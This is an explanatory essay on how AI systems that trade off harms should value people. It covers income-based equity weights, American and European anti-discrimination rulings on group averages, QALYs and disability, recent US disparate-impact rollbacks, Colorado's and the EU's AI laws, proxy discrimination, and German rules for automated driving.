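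### Should governments leave redistribution to taxes?

The main economic argument against equity weights is that cash usually helps poor people more cheaply. In the two-group example, a dollar counts for about 4.7 times as much in the poorer group as in the richer one. A weighted analysis would therefore justify charging a richer person up to $28 for a measure that gives a poorer person $6 worth of safety. If the richer person gave the poorer one $10 in cash instead, both would be better off.

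Hemel describes a more general version of this argument, which Kaplow and the legal scholar Steven Shavell made in 1994. Regulations that treat people worse as their incomes rise give them less reason to earn more, just as high taxes on well-paid people do. Redistributing through regulation therefore shares this drawback with taxation, and it also gives people more or less safety than they would choose. Hemel adds that analysts who use weights usually count the benefits of redistribution but leave out the loss from people working less.

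There are exceptions. Better public transport, for instance, may help low-paid workers get to their jobs, so it can redistribute while reducing work less than cash would. The argument also depends on someone actually using the tax system to redistribute. Zachary Liscow, who defended OMB's weights in a 2024 article with Sunstein, had argued earlier that analysts should consider who gains and loses from a legal rule when later taxes are unlikely to undo its effects. Other scholars Hemel cites argue that redistributing through regulation can be politically easier than doing so through taxes.

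Hemel answers that weights also need a president's support, and that a president who supports them could instead push for changes in tax law, or shift money through tax regulations and enforcement without Congress. This is a good reply to someone advising a president, but it is less convincing for an official who has to decide on one regulation this year and has no reason to expect a tax change that would compensate the losers.

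### When the deployer of an AI system cannot tax

A company that charges for its product often has the next best thing to a tax, which is to change the price. Suppose a company sells the $9 safety measure as a feature of its software and has to include it for everyone. If it charges poorer customers $5 and richer customers $13, it still covers its costs. The poorer group gains $1 a head and the richer group gains $5. Using equity weights to decide whether to include the feature would have produced either no protection for anyone or a loss for the poorer group. (The company would need to know customers' incomes, and richer customers might switch to a competitor.)

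A benefits agency is in a different position because claimants don't pay for its AI system. They do bear its errors and delays, but income weights make no difference when the same people bear both. If everyone affected has the same income, the weight cancels out because it multiplies the value of a shorter wait and the harm of a wrongful refusal by the same number.

Weights matter if the harms fall on different people. On one reading of the survey by Dong and colleagues, the average respondent would accept one more wrongful refusal to save about 42 weeks of waiting, so a fast setting that saves 50 weeks per refusal is narrowly worthwhile. Suppose the claimants it wrongly refuses have half the income of those whose wait it shortens. Both harms are largely financial, since payments are late or missing, so income weights can reasonably apply. A refusal would then count as much as 111 weeks of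 waiting, and the agency should choose the careful setting. The agency would still have to find out who gets refused, which would be useful even without a formula.

Income weights are inappropriate when a system trades lives against lives. They exist because money is worth more to people who have less of it, which is not a reason to save one person rather than another. If an ambulance dispatcher's software applied the weights to the uniform VSL of $12 million, it would value preventing a death at $31.7 million in the poorer group and $6.8 million in the richer one. It would then send an ambulance to a poorer patient even if a richer one were four times as likely to be saved by it.

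A deployer also has less authority than a government to choose the exponent. Viscusi complained that OMB's weights reflected the Biden administration's values rather than society's, and a company's weights would have even less claim to reflect society's values. Leaving the weights out is also a choice about whose losses matter, but customers are more likely to expect it. A public agency with a legal duty to help people in need has a stronger case for using weights than a shop does.

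Equity weights in a single system probably have a negligible effect on how much people work, since hardly anyone would turn down a pay rise to move up one queue. The effect could become significant if many systems used the same weights. If a person's income rose from $40,000 to $80,000, their weight would fall by 62 per cent in every system, and they might lose priority for housing repairs, appointments and refunds in the same year that they started paying more tax.

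## What does anti-discrimination law say about group averages?

American and European courts have mostly ruled that an accurate average for a sex or race does not justify treating an individual member worse. Anti-discrimination law protects people on low incomes much less, so an AI system might lawfully vary its valuations by income but not by sex. But the leading judgments concern pensions, insurance and hiring, so applying them to an AI system's valuations is an inference rather than settled law.

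### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group. A hiring system that deducts points from women is disparate treatment. One that deducts points for career breaks may have a disparate impact on women, because more women than men take time out to look after children.

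The main statute against discrimination in American workplaces is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. The idea of disparate impact comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co*. Black employees at a power plant had challenged a rule that workers needed a diploma and passing test scores. An appeals court let the rule stand because it saw no discriminatory purpose. The Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are fair in form but discriminatory in operation.

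Regulators use a rule of thumb, quoted in an appeals court opinion on Justia, that generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate. An employer that hires 50 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants has a ratio of 0.7 and fails the test. It can still defend its hiring practice by showing that the job requires it. Title VII has only narrow exceptions for disparate treatment.

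The US Constitution gives less protection against disparate impact. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the Supreme Court considered a police recruitment test that excluded a disproportionate number of Black applicants. It held that unequal results don't violate the Constitution without a discriminatory purpose. A disparate-impact claim therefore usually needs a statute that allows it.

### Los Angeles v. Manhart

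The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power gave equal monthly pensions to retired men and women with the same age, salary and length of service. Women live longer on average, so the average woman's pension cost more. The department therefore made its 2,000 female employees contribute 14.84 per cent more than comparable men, which left them with less take-home pay.

In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the department violated Title VII by requiring women to contribute more than men to its pension plan. Both sides accepted that women live longer on average. The department argued that women would get the extra money back in retirement, and that equal contributions would make men subsidise them. The court replied that Title VII protects individuals, and that many women die before the average man. Those women would have paid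 more throughout their careers without receiving more in retirement.

Men and women overlap a great deal even where their averages differ. In 1975, a federal court in Oregon found that when men and women are matched by age at death as closely as possible, only 16 per cent of women outlive their male counterparts.

The justices also rejected the department's argument that it was charging for longevity, a "factor other than sex", because it had used only sex to predict how long each employee would live. They added that statisticians could also find differences in life expectancy between races, and that nobody could read Title VII as allowing lower take-home pay for one race on that basis. They noted that men's heavier smoking might explain a significant part of the gap between the sexes.

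The subsidy argument failed because group insurance always makes lower-risk people subsidise higher-risk ones. For example, unmarried workers help pay for the pensions of married workers' spouses. Each man's subsidy would also have been small. If 10,000 men each contributed $100 a month and 2,000 women each contributed $114.84, a single contribution that raised the same total would be $102.47. Each man would pay about 2.5 per cent more, and each woman about 11 per cent less.

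Chief Justice Warren Burger disagreed, writing that insurers had used tables based on sex since at least 1843, that the tables were accurate, and that employers could not know when any one person would die. Justice Harry Blackmun, who accepted the result with reservations, also noted that an employer can test a job applicant's skills but cannot predict when an employee will die. These are good reasons for using some kind of average but weaker reasons for using averages by sex, because a pooled contribution would have funded the same pensions.

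The court limited its ruling in ways that matter for AI systems. An employer could still consider the numbers of men and women it employed when estimating a pension plan's total cost. It could also set aside equal sums for each employee and let retirees buy an annuity (a regular income for life) on the open market, even if insurers charged women more. The court ordered no refunds, because pension managers could reasonably have thought the practice lawful.

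### Arizona v. Norris

Arizona's pension scheme for state employees reversed the arrangement. Men and women could save the same amount, but women who chose an annuity received less each month. Nathalie Norris was saving $199.50 a month. Education Week (1983) reported that she would receive $320 a month for life, while a man with the same investment would receive $354.

Arizona said that the men's and women's annuities were worth the same on average. An actuary values an annuity by multiplying each future payment by the chance that the person will live to collect it, then adding these amounts. Ignoring interest, a man who collects $354 a month for 15 years gets $63,720. A woman who gets $320 a month receives the same total if she collects for about 16.6 years.

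In *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected as circular the argument that the annuities for men and women had equal value. They have equal value only if the actuary uses sex to predict how long people will live, which the Court had already ruled out in *Manhart*. A woman who lives exactly 15 years after retiring would get $6,120 less than a man who does the same. The insurers' tables ignored smoking, drinking, weight and medical history, and one company treated each woman as a man six years younger.

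An organisation that buys an AI system might be tempted to use two of Arizona's other defences. The state pointed out that employees could choose other forms of payment on equal terms, and that private insurers had drawn up the tables. Neither defence excused it. Arizona had selected the companies and signed contracts with them, and an employer that cannot find a supplier willing to treat its staff equally must provide the benefit itself or not offer it. By the same reasoning, an American employer would probably be responsible for a vendor's software that used one valuation for men and another for women, even if every competing product did the same.

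In his dissent, Justice Lewis Powell (1983) warned that employers might stop offering annuities. He had some reason to worry, because men may avoid a voluntary annuity priced for people who live longer than they do. But the majority noted that two insurers already offered plans that treated the sexes equally. A different majority of justices reduced the ruling's impact by applying it only to benefits earned from contributions made after the decision.

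### Test-Achats and insurance in Europe

A 2004 European directive barred insurers from letting a customer's sex affect premiums or benefits, but let member states make exceptions where accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance. Test-Achats, a consumer organisation, and two individuals challenged it.

In March 2011 the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the exception, with effect from 21 December 2012, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*. Its reasoning was narrower than the American court's. The court reasoned that the directive aimed to introduce equal premiums and so already treated men and women as being in comparable situations, and that an exception with no end date worked against that aim. It did not say that every use of a true average about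 one sex is unlawful.

Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court, had gone further in her opinion in *Association Belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats & Ors* (Kokott, 2010). She objected to using sex as a substitute for other things that affect risk, such as work, diet and exercise. Those are harder to record and check, but she did not think that justified using sex instead. She compared the practice to charging people more for health insurance because their skin colour affects their risk of skin cancer, and cited the US pension ruling in support.

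According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011), insurers could still use sex to estimate total claims, set aside reserves and target advertising, as long as no individual's price depended on it. They could also use a factor correlated with sex if it was a risk factor in its own right. They could still use age and disability because the ruling did not cover them.

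An AI developer could apply the Commission's distinction by checking whether a variable still predicts the harm within each sex. If women with low savings suffer more from a wrongful refusal than women with high savings, and the same is true of men, then savings help predict the harm beyond what sex alone predicts. A variable that doesn't predict the harm after controlling for sex is probably just a proxy for sex.

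The two legal systems have opposite gaps. *Manhart* applies to employers but not to insurers selling on the open market. The European directive applies to private insurance, but the Commission said that a separate directive still allowed workplace pensions to pay men and women different benefits if actuarial data justified it. Whether a valuation is lawful can therefore depend as much on who offers the service as on how accurate the average is.

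### Adjusting test scores by race

Title VII has always allowed ability tests. The U.S. Code (1995) permits an employer to use a professionally developed test that is not designed, intended or used to discriminate. In the 1980s many state employment offices tried to offset racial gaps on a federal aptitude test by reporting each applicant's percentile within their own racial group. Two applicants of different races who gave the same answers could then have different scores, and an employer might see only the adjusted scores.

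The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned race-norming in employment-related tests. Employers may not adjust scores, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The ban has no exception for adjustments that help a disadvantaged group.

A group-specific valuation can produce the sort of cut-off that the 1991 Act forbids. Suppose hiring software estimates the probability that an applicant will do the job well. If the employer thinks that missing a good applicant is four times as bad as interviewing a poor one, it should interview anyone with a probability of at least 20 per cent. If it thinks the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. An employer that used the first ratio for women and the second for men would have different cut-off scores by sex, regardless of which survey the ratios came from. A court would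 still have to decide that the software's output counts as an employment-related test, but this seems likely when the output is the main basis for choosing whom to interview.

### What courts award for a death or injury

American courts put different values on different people's lives when they award damages. Posner and Sunstein (2004), in *Dollars and Death*, contrast this with regulation. At the time, the EPA valued every life at about $6 million, while awards for wrongful death ran from a few thousand dollars to tens of millions. Most states based awards on the income the victim would have earned and the support relatives had lost. These awards left out the value of life to the person who died, which is what a VSL mainly measures.

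The fund for families of people killed in the attacks of 11 September 2001 mixed the two approaches. For each victim, it awarded a standard $250,000, another $100,000 for a surviving spouse and for each child, and the victim's expected lost earnings. Payments to 2,878 families ranged from $250,000 to $7.1 million and averaged $2.1 million.

Courts can estimate an adult's lost earnings from past pay, but for young children, who have no pay history, expert witnesses have often used tables of average earnings or working life by race and sex. These tables carry past discrimination into new awards, and they also make some children cheaper to injure. Suppose removing lead paint from a flat costs a landlord $15,000 and prevents a 1-in-100 chance of poisoning a child. If a court would award $2 million, the expected liability is $20,000, so removing the paint saves money. If using a table halves the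 award, the expected liability is $10,000, and leaving the paint is cheaper. Property-management software that minimised costs would then protect some children and not others, even if nobody had programmed it to value them differently.

Some judges have rejected these tables. In *McMillan v. City of New York* (2008), the federal judge Jack Weinstein rejected race-based estimates of life expectancy for a man paralysed in a ferry crash. In *G.M.M. v. Kimpson* (2015), a lead-poisoning case in New York, he refused to let the defence use a child's Hispanic ethnicity to argue for lower damages. Other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's rulings, but since 2020 California law has forbidden reducing damages for lost earnings because of race, ethnicity or gender.

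A European case raised the same issue with the sexes reversed. A Finnish man injured at work received a smaller lump sum than a woman of the same age would have, because men die younger on average. In 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-318/13 that European law on equal treatment in social security did not allow this.

Posner and Sunstein wanted regulators to drop the single value of a statistical life (VSL) and move towards the courts' approach, partly so that regulators would count losses to dependants. They also wanted courts to compensate for the lost life itself, which they thought would at least double the average award for a wrongful death. Their argument supports valuing a person's losses from that person's own pay, but not from the average pay of their race.

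### Disability and the value of an extra year

Health economists often measure benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which multiply each year of life by a score for its quality. A year in full health counts as 1. A treatment that adds ten years to the life of someone whose condition has a score of 0.6 produces 6 QALYs, compared with 10 for someone in full health. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is valued at $600,000 for the disabled person and $1 million for the other.

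Oregon wanted to extend Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, to more residents. To afford this, the state ranked 709 pairs of conditions and treatments and planned to pay for only the top 587. The ranking drew partly on a telephone survey about how bad it would be to live with various symptoms and limitations. In August 1992 the federal government rejected the plan, saying it would violate the Americans with Disabilities Act because the survey reflected a belief that a disabled person's life is worth less. The government approved a revised plan in 1993.

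Part of the objection was about whose preferences the state had used. Most people who answer such a survey have never lived with the conditions they are scoring. Oregon could have asked disabled people instead, which would probably have raised many of the scores, but any score below 1 would still have made extending a disabled person's life count for less.

Congress has since written limits on such measures into law:

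- The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The ban extends to similar measures that discount a life because of disability.
- The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies to Medicare's negotiations over drug prices. Officials may not use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as less valuable.
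- A 2024 regulation from the Department of Health and Human Services covers hospitals and other organisations that receive its funding. They may not use a measure that discounts the value of extending life because of disability to deny people care or give them less of it.

The two statutes apply until Congress changes them, but the department can amend the 2024 regulation without Congress. That regulation was still in force at the end of 2025, although a group of states had sued over the wider set of rules that includes it. A hospital relying on it should check the current text.

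None of these rules stops researchers from calculating QALYs. A system can also count every added year of life equally and use quality scores only for treatments that improve a patient's condition. In the example, the ten years would then count the same for both patients. This avoids the discount for disability, but some people will object that it doesn't account for whether a patient spends the added years in good health or in severe pain.

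### Applying the law to each kind of valuation

Separate valuations by race or sex face the greatest legal difficulty. Suppose an American employer's safety software used the median VSLs that Kniesner and Viscusi calculated from earnings, $8.9 million for Black workers and $11.3 million for White workers. The software would buy White workers, but not Black workers, a $10 device that cuts the wearer's risk of death by one in a million. A court would very probably call this disparate treatment, and *Manhart* suggests the accuracy of the averages would not be a defence.

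It is less clear how a court would treat a group-specific valuation that gave people something different but not obviously worse. If women on average preferred a slower and more accurate complaints system than men did, an employer might claim to be giving each sex what it wanted. But a woman who preferred a quick answer could still argue that the employer had ignored her wishes because of her sex. Letting everyone choose between the two settings would be much safer.

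Government bodies also have to satisfy the Constitution, and saving effort is a poor reason for using sex as a proxy for individual circumstances. In a 1977 case about survivors' benefits, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that paid widows automatically but made widowers prove that they had depended on their wives. The government had assumed, without checking, that the rule was cheaper than asking everyone for proof.

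Income is usually a legally safer basis for valuation. Most American anti-discrimination statutes don't protect it, and courts generally uphold a government classification by income unless it is "patently arbitrary" and has no rational link to a legitimate aim, in the words of an opinion reproduced by the University of Central Florida. But income is correlated with race and sex, so a rate based on it could still have a disparate impact where a statute covers the decision. European law is less clear. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Kokott quotes, includes "property" and "social origin" among the prohibited grounds of discrimination, but it is debatable whether that would stop a public body from giving poorer people a lower valuation.

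The same difference applies to equity weights. In 1974 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Florida tax exemption for widows but not widowers, citing women's much lower earnings. Five years later it struck down an Alabama law under which husbands but not wives could be ordered to pay alimony. In that judgment, excerpted in Oregon State University's *Equal Protection*, the Court explained that a state may not classify people by sex to help those in need if a neutral rule would work as well. Courts are even stricter about classifications by race.

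A weight based on income is that kind of neutral rule, and it is also more accurate than one based on average earnings by race. In Kniesner and Viscusi's figures, a White worker at the 10th percentile of earnings makes less than a third as much as a Black worker at the 90th. A weight based on racial averages would still give more weight to a dollar that went to the Black worker.

A pooled valuation avoids disparate treatment but can still have a disparate impact. Suppose a benefits agency uses one exchange rate for everyone and chooses a fast setting, and most of the extra wrongful refusals fall on disabled people because their claims are more complicated. Where a statute allows a disparate-impact claim, the agency would probably have to justify the setting and explain why it rejected less harmful alternatives. The agency could keep the single exchange rate and send complicated claims to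 staff, whoever made them. Federal agencies have recently retreated from enforcing disparate-impact claims.

Such changes are safer when made before the system produces results. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because of the racial pattern in the scores. The city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit, but the Court held that discarding the results for that reason was itself disparate treatment unless the city had strong evidence that it would have lost. A developer who tests several settings on past cases and picks one for everybody before launch is in a better position than one who overrides individual decisions afterwards. Neither *Manhart* nor the European guidelines would prevent the developer from using group data for that test, since both allow it for estimating totals.

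## Which rules apply to AI systems that trade off harms?

As of December 2026, neither American nor European law sets the rate at which most AI systems must trade off harms. The clearest limit is in automated driving, where German and EU rules forbid software from weighing people's lives by personal features such as age. In other fields, the law mostly restricts how deployers may use group membership. US federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing rules against disparate impact, and the European Union has postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or later.

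### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (White House, 2025). It commits the government to ending disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Agencies must give low priority to enforcing any statute or regulation that includes such liability, and the attorney general must consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it.

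An executive order can't repeal a statute, however. In 1991, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII, the employment law applied in *Manhart*. A job applicant can still sue over hiring software that has an unjustified disparate impact, but probably without help from the federal government.

Benefit claimants and patients have weaker legal protection. Title VI of the same 1964 Act forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money, but the statute covers only intentional discrimination. Agencies banned disparate impact through regulations, and they have been withdrawing those bans. The Department of Justice (2025) withdrew its ban on 10 December 2025, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) withdrew its ban on 11 June 2026. The Labor Department's change took effect on 2 July, according to the National Law Review's *Title VI Shift*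 (2026), and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) followed on 23 July.

In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court had already ruled that private individuals can't sue to enforce agencies' disparate-impact regulations under Title VI. Once an agency withdraws its own regulations, nobody can bring a disparate-impact claim under Title VI against a programme it funds.

Suppose a state welfare office funded by HHS picks a fast setting that wrongly refuses more claims, and most of the additional wrongful refusals fall on Black claimants. Before July 2026, HHS could have demanded a justification for the setting. Now HHS needs evidence that the office meant to discriminate. It says it will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it looks for intent.

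These regulations never covered disability, but other statutes entitle disabled people to reasonable changes in how an agency handles their cases. The agency may therefore still have to let staff decide some complicated claims that its software would get wrong.

### Tools that guide patient care

Section 92.210 of the health department's regulations bars hospitals and insurers that take federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through tools that support decisions about patients. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these characteristics as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. This describes the rule as it appeared in late July 2026 in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

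*Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter from the HHS Office for Civil Rights under the previous administration, gives examples of what this means in practice. One is a flowchart for emergency triage that screens out disabled patients without assessing each person's health. Another is an equation for kidney function that gives a different result if the doctor enters "Black". A widely used version multiplied a Black patient's result by about 1.16. That would turn a score of 18 into 21, and American patients generally start to earn time on the transplant waiting list at 20 or below. The adjustment therefore had much the same effect as a stricter threshold for Black patients.

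The letter doesn't ban the equation. A hospital can switch to a version without race, or make sure that Black patients don't lose referrals because of the adjustment. The letter also suggests that race will get more scrutiny than age, which is more likely to serve a clinical purpose. A triage tool that used age to predict survival would therefore be easier to defend than one that used race, though neither would automatically be safe.

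A federal court has struck down parts of the 2024 regulation that concern gender identity, but a Federal Register notice of 2 June 2026 does not list section 92.210 among them. The section therefore appears to remain in force, though its scope is less certain. The duty to search for risky tools applies to inputs that "measure" race or another protected characteristic, which may exclude postcodes and past medical spending. HHS has also dropped disparate impact under Title VI, so it might not pursue a hospital whose tool disadvantages Black patients without using race.

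### Credit

Lenders also trade off harms when they set a threshold, because a stricter one prevents some defaults but turns away more people who would have repaid. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids them to discriminate on grounds including race, sex, age and income from public assistance, so a lender could not lawfully apply a stricter threshold to applicants because they receive welfare. Few American statutes protect welfare claimants in this way.

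The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes the regulation under that Act, published a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test", its version of disparate impact. The rule took effect on 21 July. Husch Blackwell (2026), a law firm, notes that the bureau had never taken this position in nearly 50 years, and that most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received opposed the change. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that criticises the change, traces the old wording to 1977.

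Courts may not accept the CFPB's new reading of ECOA, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) points out. Borrowers can generally sue for up to five years after a violation, so a lender that stops checking for disparate impact now could still be sued in 2031 over its 2026 lending decisions if courts reject that reading.

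### Colorado and the other states

In 2024 Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI, which would have required companies to take care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that drops this duty, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The senator who sponsored both laws told CBS News (2026) that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

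The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, education, health care and public benefits. A deployer must tell people that it uses such software. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, offer a review by a person with the power to change the result.

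None of this requires anyone to disclose an exchange rate. The closest provision requires a developer to tell deployers about updates that are likely to affect the software's output, including changes to model parameters and default settings. A vendor that changed its default from careful to fast would probably have to tell the agencies using the software, and an agency that had never thought about the rate would at least learn that it had changed.

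The new law leaves existing statutes to govern discrimination and divides liability between developer and deployer according to fault. A contract can't make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Health providers in Colorado are exempt from most of the notice and review duties, but the section on liability still applies to them.

The law has large gaps. It excludes routine scheduling, customer service triage and "differentiated product recommendations", so it would probably not cover an assistant that steers wealthy users towards more expensive flights. It also defines a deployer as a person doing business in Colorado, which clearly includes a contractor that runs a benefits system but less obviously includes the state agency itself.

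Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and most offenders will first get 60 days to fix the violation. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that businesses have only a promise that enforcement will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". He asks for a grace period of at least twelve months. In *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law. On 20 November, in *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date for both Colorado's law and California's rules on automated decisions.

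### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 classifies software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who gets essential benefits, or if it ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027 and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

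When the duties start, developers will have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document the system and make human oversight possible. Before using a high-risk system, public bodies will have to assess how it could affect people's fundamental rights. The Act also requires developers to judge that the remaining risks are acceptable. It doesn't set a rate for trading one harm against another, so a benefits system could comply whether it treated one wrongful refusal as equal to 20 weeks of waiting or to 100, provided the developer could defend the choice.

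A European directive from 2000 already applies to these systems. It forbids direct and indirect discrimination by race or ethnic origin, including in social protection and health care. (Indirect discrimination is roughly the European term for disparate impact.) In the welfare office example, a European claimant from an ethnic minority could therefore still challenge the fast setting without proving that anyone meant to discriminate.

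### Checking a rate without using the data to set it

A pooled rate can hurt one group more than others, and a deployer can't find out whether it does without knowing who belongs to which group. Yet the law often restricts that information because it could cause harm if it influenced decisions.

American credit law bars most lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex, with exceptions such as mortgage monitoring and some self-tests. Many lenders instead estimate race from surnames and addresses. Errors in these estimates make any gap between groups look smaller. If two groups are the same size and the estimate is wrong for one person in five, a true gap of 2 percentage points will look like 1.2.

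The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the use of data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and some other characteristics unless an exception applies. Sex, age and income are not on the list, so a deployer can check for gaps in those fairly easily. For the rest, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 lets developers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. The conditions are, in substance:

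- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The developer limits re-use, protects people's identities and controls who has access.
- Nobody outside the organisation gets the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the period for keeping them ends.
- The developer records why it needed them.

This permission covered developers, although the deployer often sees how decisions turn out. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk, so anyone relying on it should check the amended text.

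A developer that found more wrongful refusals among an ethnic minority could use the permission to choose a more careful setting for everybody, or to fix the input that caused the errors. But giving the minority its own setting would require the system to use each claimant's ethnicity in every decision. That goes well beyond detecting and correcting bias, and the GDPR separately restricts fully automated decisions based on such data.

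Deleting the data also makes it harder to repeat the check after an update. A developer needs about 1,500 eligible claimants from each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference between wrongful refusal rates of 5 per cent and 3 per cent. If one group makes up 2 per cent of claimants, a random sample would need about 75,000 people.

American federal policy is mixed on whether organisations should check neutral criteria for racial impact. In July 2025 the attorney general recommended that organisations with federal funding do so. In its December 2025 rule, the Department of Justice argued that disparate-impact liability pushes organisations into costly investigations and into considering race. Pillsbury, a law firm, sees a tension between the two. The December rule removes one legal reason for doing such checks but doesn't forbid them. An organisation that changes its system after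 a check still has to avoid deciding individual cases by race.

### Proxies

Deleting a protected characteristic doesn't make a system neutral, because other data can carry much of the same information. Suppose a benefits agency has 1,000 eligible claimants in each of two districts. Ethnic minorities make up 80 per cent of these claimants in the north and 20 per cent in the south. The software has no data on ethnicity, but it uses a fast setting in the north, which wrongly refuses 5 per cent of eligible claimants, and a careful setting in the south, which wrongly refuses 3 per cent.

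| | North | South | Overall wrongful refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority claimants wrongly refused | 40 of 800 | 6 of 200 | 4.6% |
| Other claimants wrongly refused | 10 of 200 | 24 of 800 | 3.4% |

Separate settings by ethnicity would have produced a gap of 2 points. Using the district instead still produces 60 per cent of it.

The choice of what to predict can cause the same harm. In 2019, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues described in *Science* software that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care. The software ignored race and predicted each patient's future medical costs. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the software underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

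Under disparate-treatment law, much depends on why someone used the proxy. If officials picked the district because of its residents' ethnicity, that is intentional discrimination, even though ethnicity appears nowhere in the software. A system that infers each claimant's ethnicity from their name and acts on it would very probably count as disparate treatment too. Disparate treatment is much harder to prove if the software learned from old data that fast decisions "work" in the north and nobody asked why.

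Knowing about the gap isn't enough to prove discriminatory intent under the US Constitution. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a preference for veterans in state jobs, although more than 98 per cent of the state's veterans were men. It held that a discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. An agency that kept the fast setting to save time could offer the same defence.

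Disparate-impact law avoids this problem because it starts with the refusal rates, which the agency must then justify. The wrong measure can still hide small gaps. In the example, the system correctly approves 95.4 per cent of eligible minority claimants and 96.6 per cent of other eligible claimants. The ratio of these rates is 0.99, which easily passes the four-fifths rule of thumb used in hiring, even though eligible minority claimants are about a third more likely to be wrongly refused.

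Some laws deal with proxies directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, or to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. In Europe, an electricity company in Bulgaria had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and about 1.7 metres up elsewhere. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that this could be direct discrimination if ethnicity was part of the reason, and indirect discrimination otherwise. In 2022 the court also held that information which indirectly reveals a person's sexual orientation counts as sensitive data. The data rules therefore still apply when a European deployer infers a sensitive characteristic that nobody supplied.

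Using a proxy can also be legally risky when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group. In the July 2025 guidance, the attorney general warned organisations against choosing neutral criteria as stand-ins for race. An equity weight based on income is easier to defend if the deployer adopted it because money matters more to people who have less of it. A deployer whose own documents show that it chose income to favour one race risks a claim of intentional discrimination.

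### Lives in the path of a car

In June 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. When an accident is unavoidable, the ninth rule forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

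Those last two provisions seem to conflict, because reducing the number of injuries can mean hitting one person to spare two. The commission reasons that when the choice is made before a journey, nobody knows who will be in danger, so software that lowers the risk to every road user equally is in everyone's interest. It distinguishes this from deciding to sacrifice an identified person for the sake of others. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had taken a similar view in 2006, when it struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground.

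Respondents to the Moral Machine survey generally preferred to spare the young, but a car that acted on this preference would break the rule.

Germany carried the principle into its Road Traffic Act in July 2021, for vehicles that can drive without a human driver in approved areas. Under section 1e, such a vehicle needs an accident-avoidance system that works as follows:

1. It aims to avoid and reduce harm.
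2. If it can't avoid all harm, it considers the importance of what is at stake and gives human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one life or another, it gives no further weight to personal features.

An EU regulation of August 2022 on approving fully automated vehicles contains the same ban on weighting by personal characteristics. The AI Act mostly leaves cars to vehicle regulations like this one.

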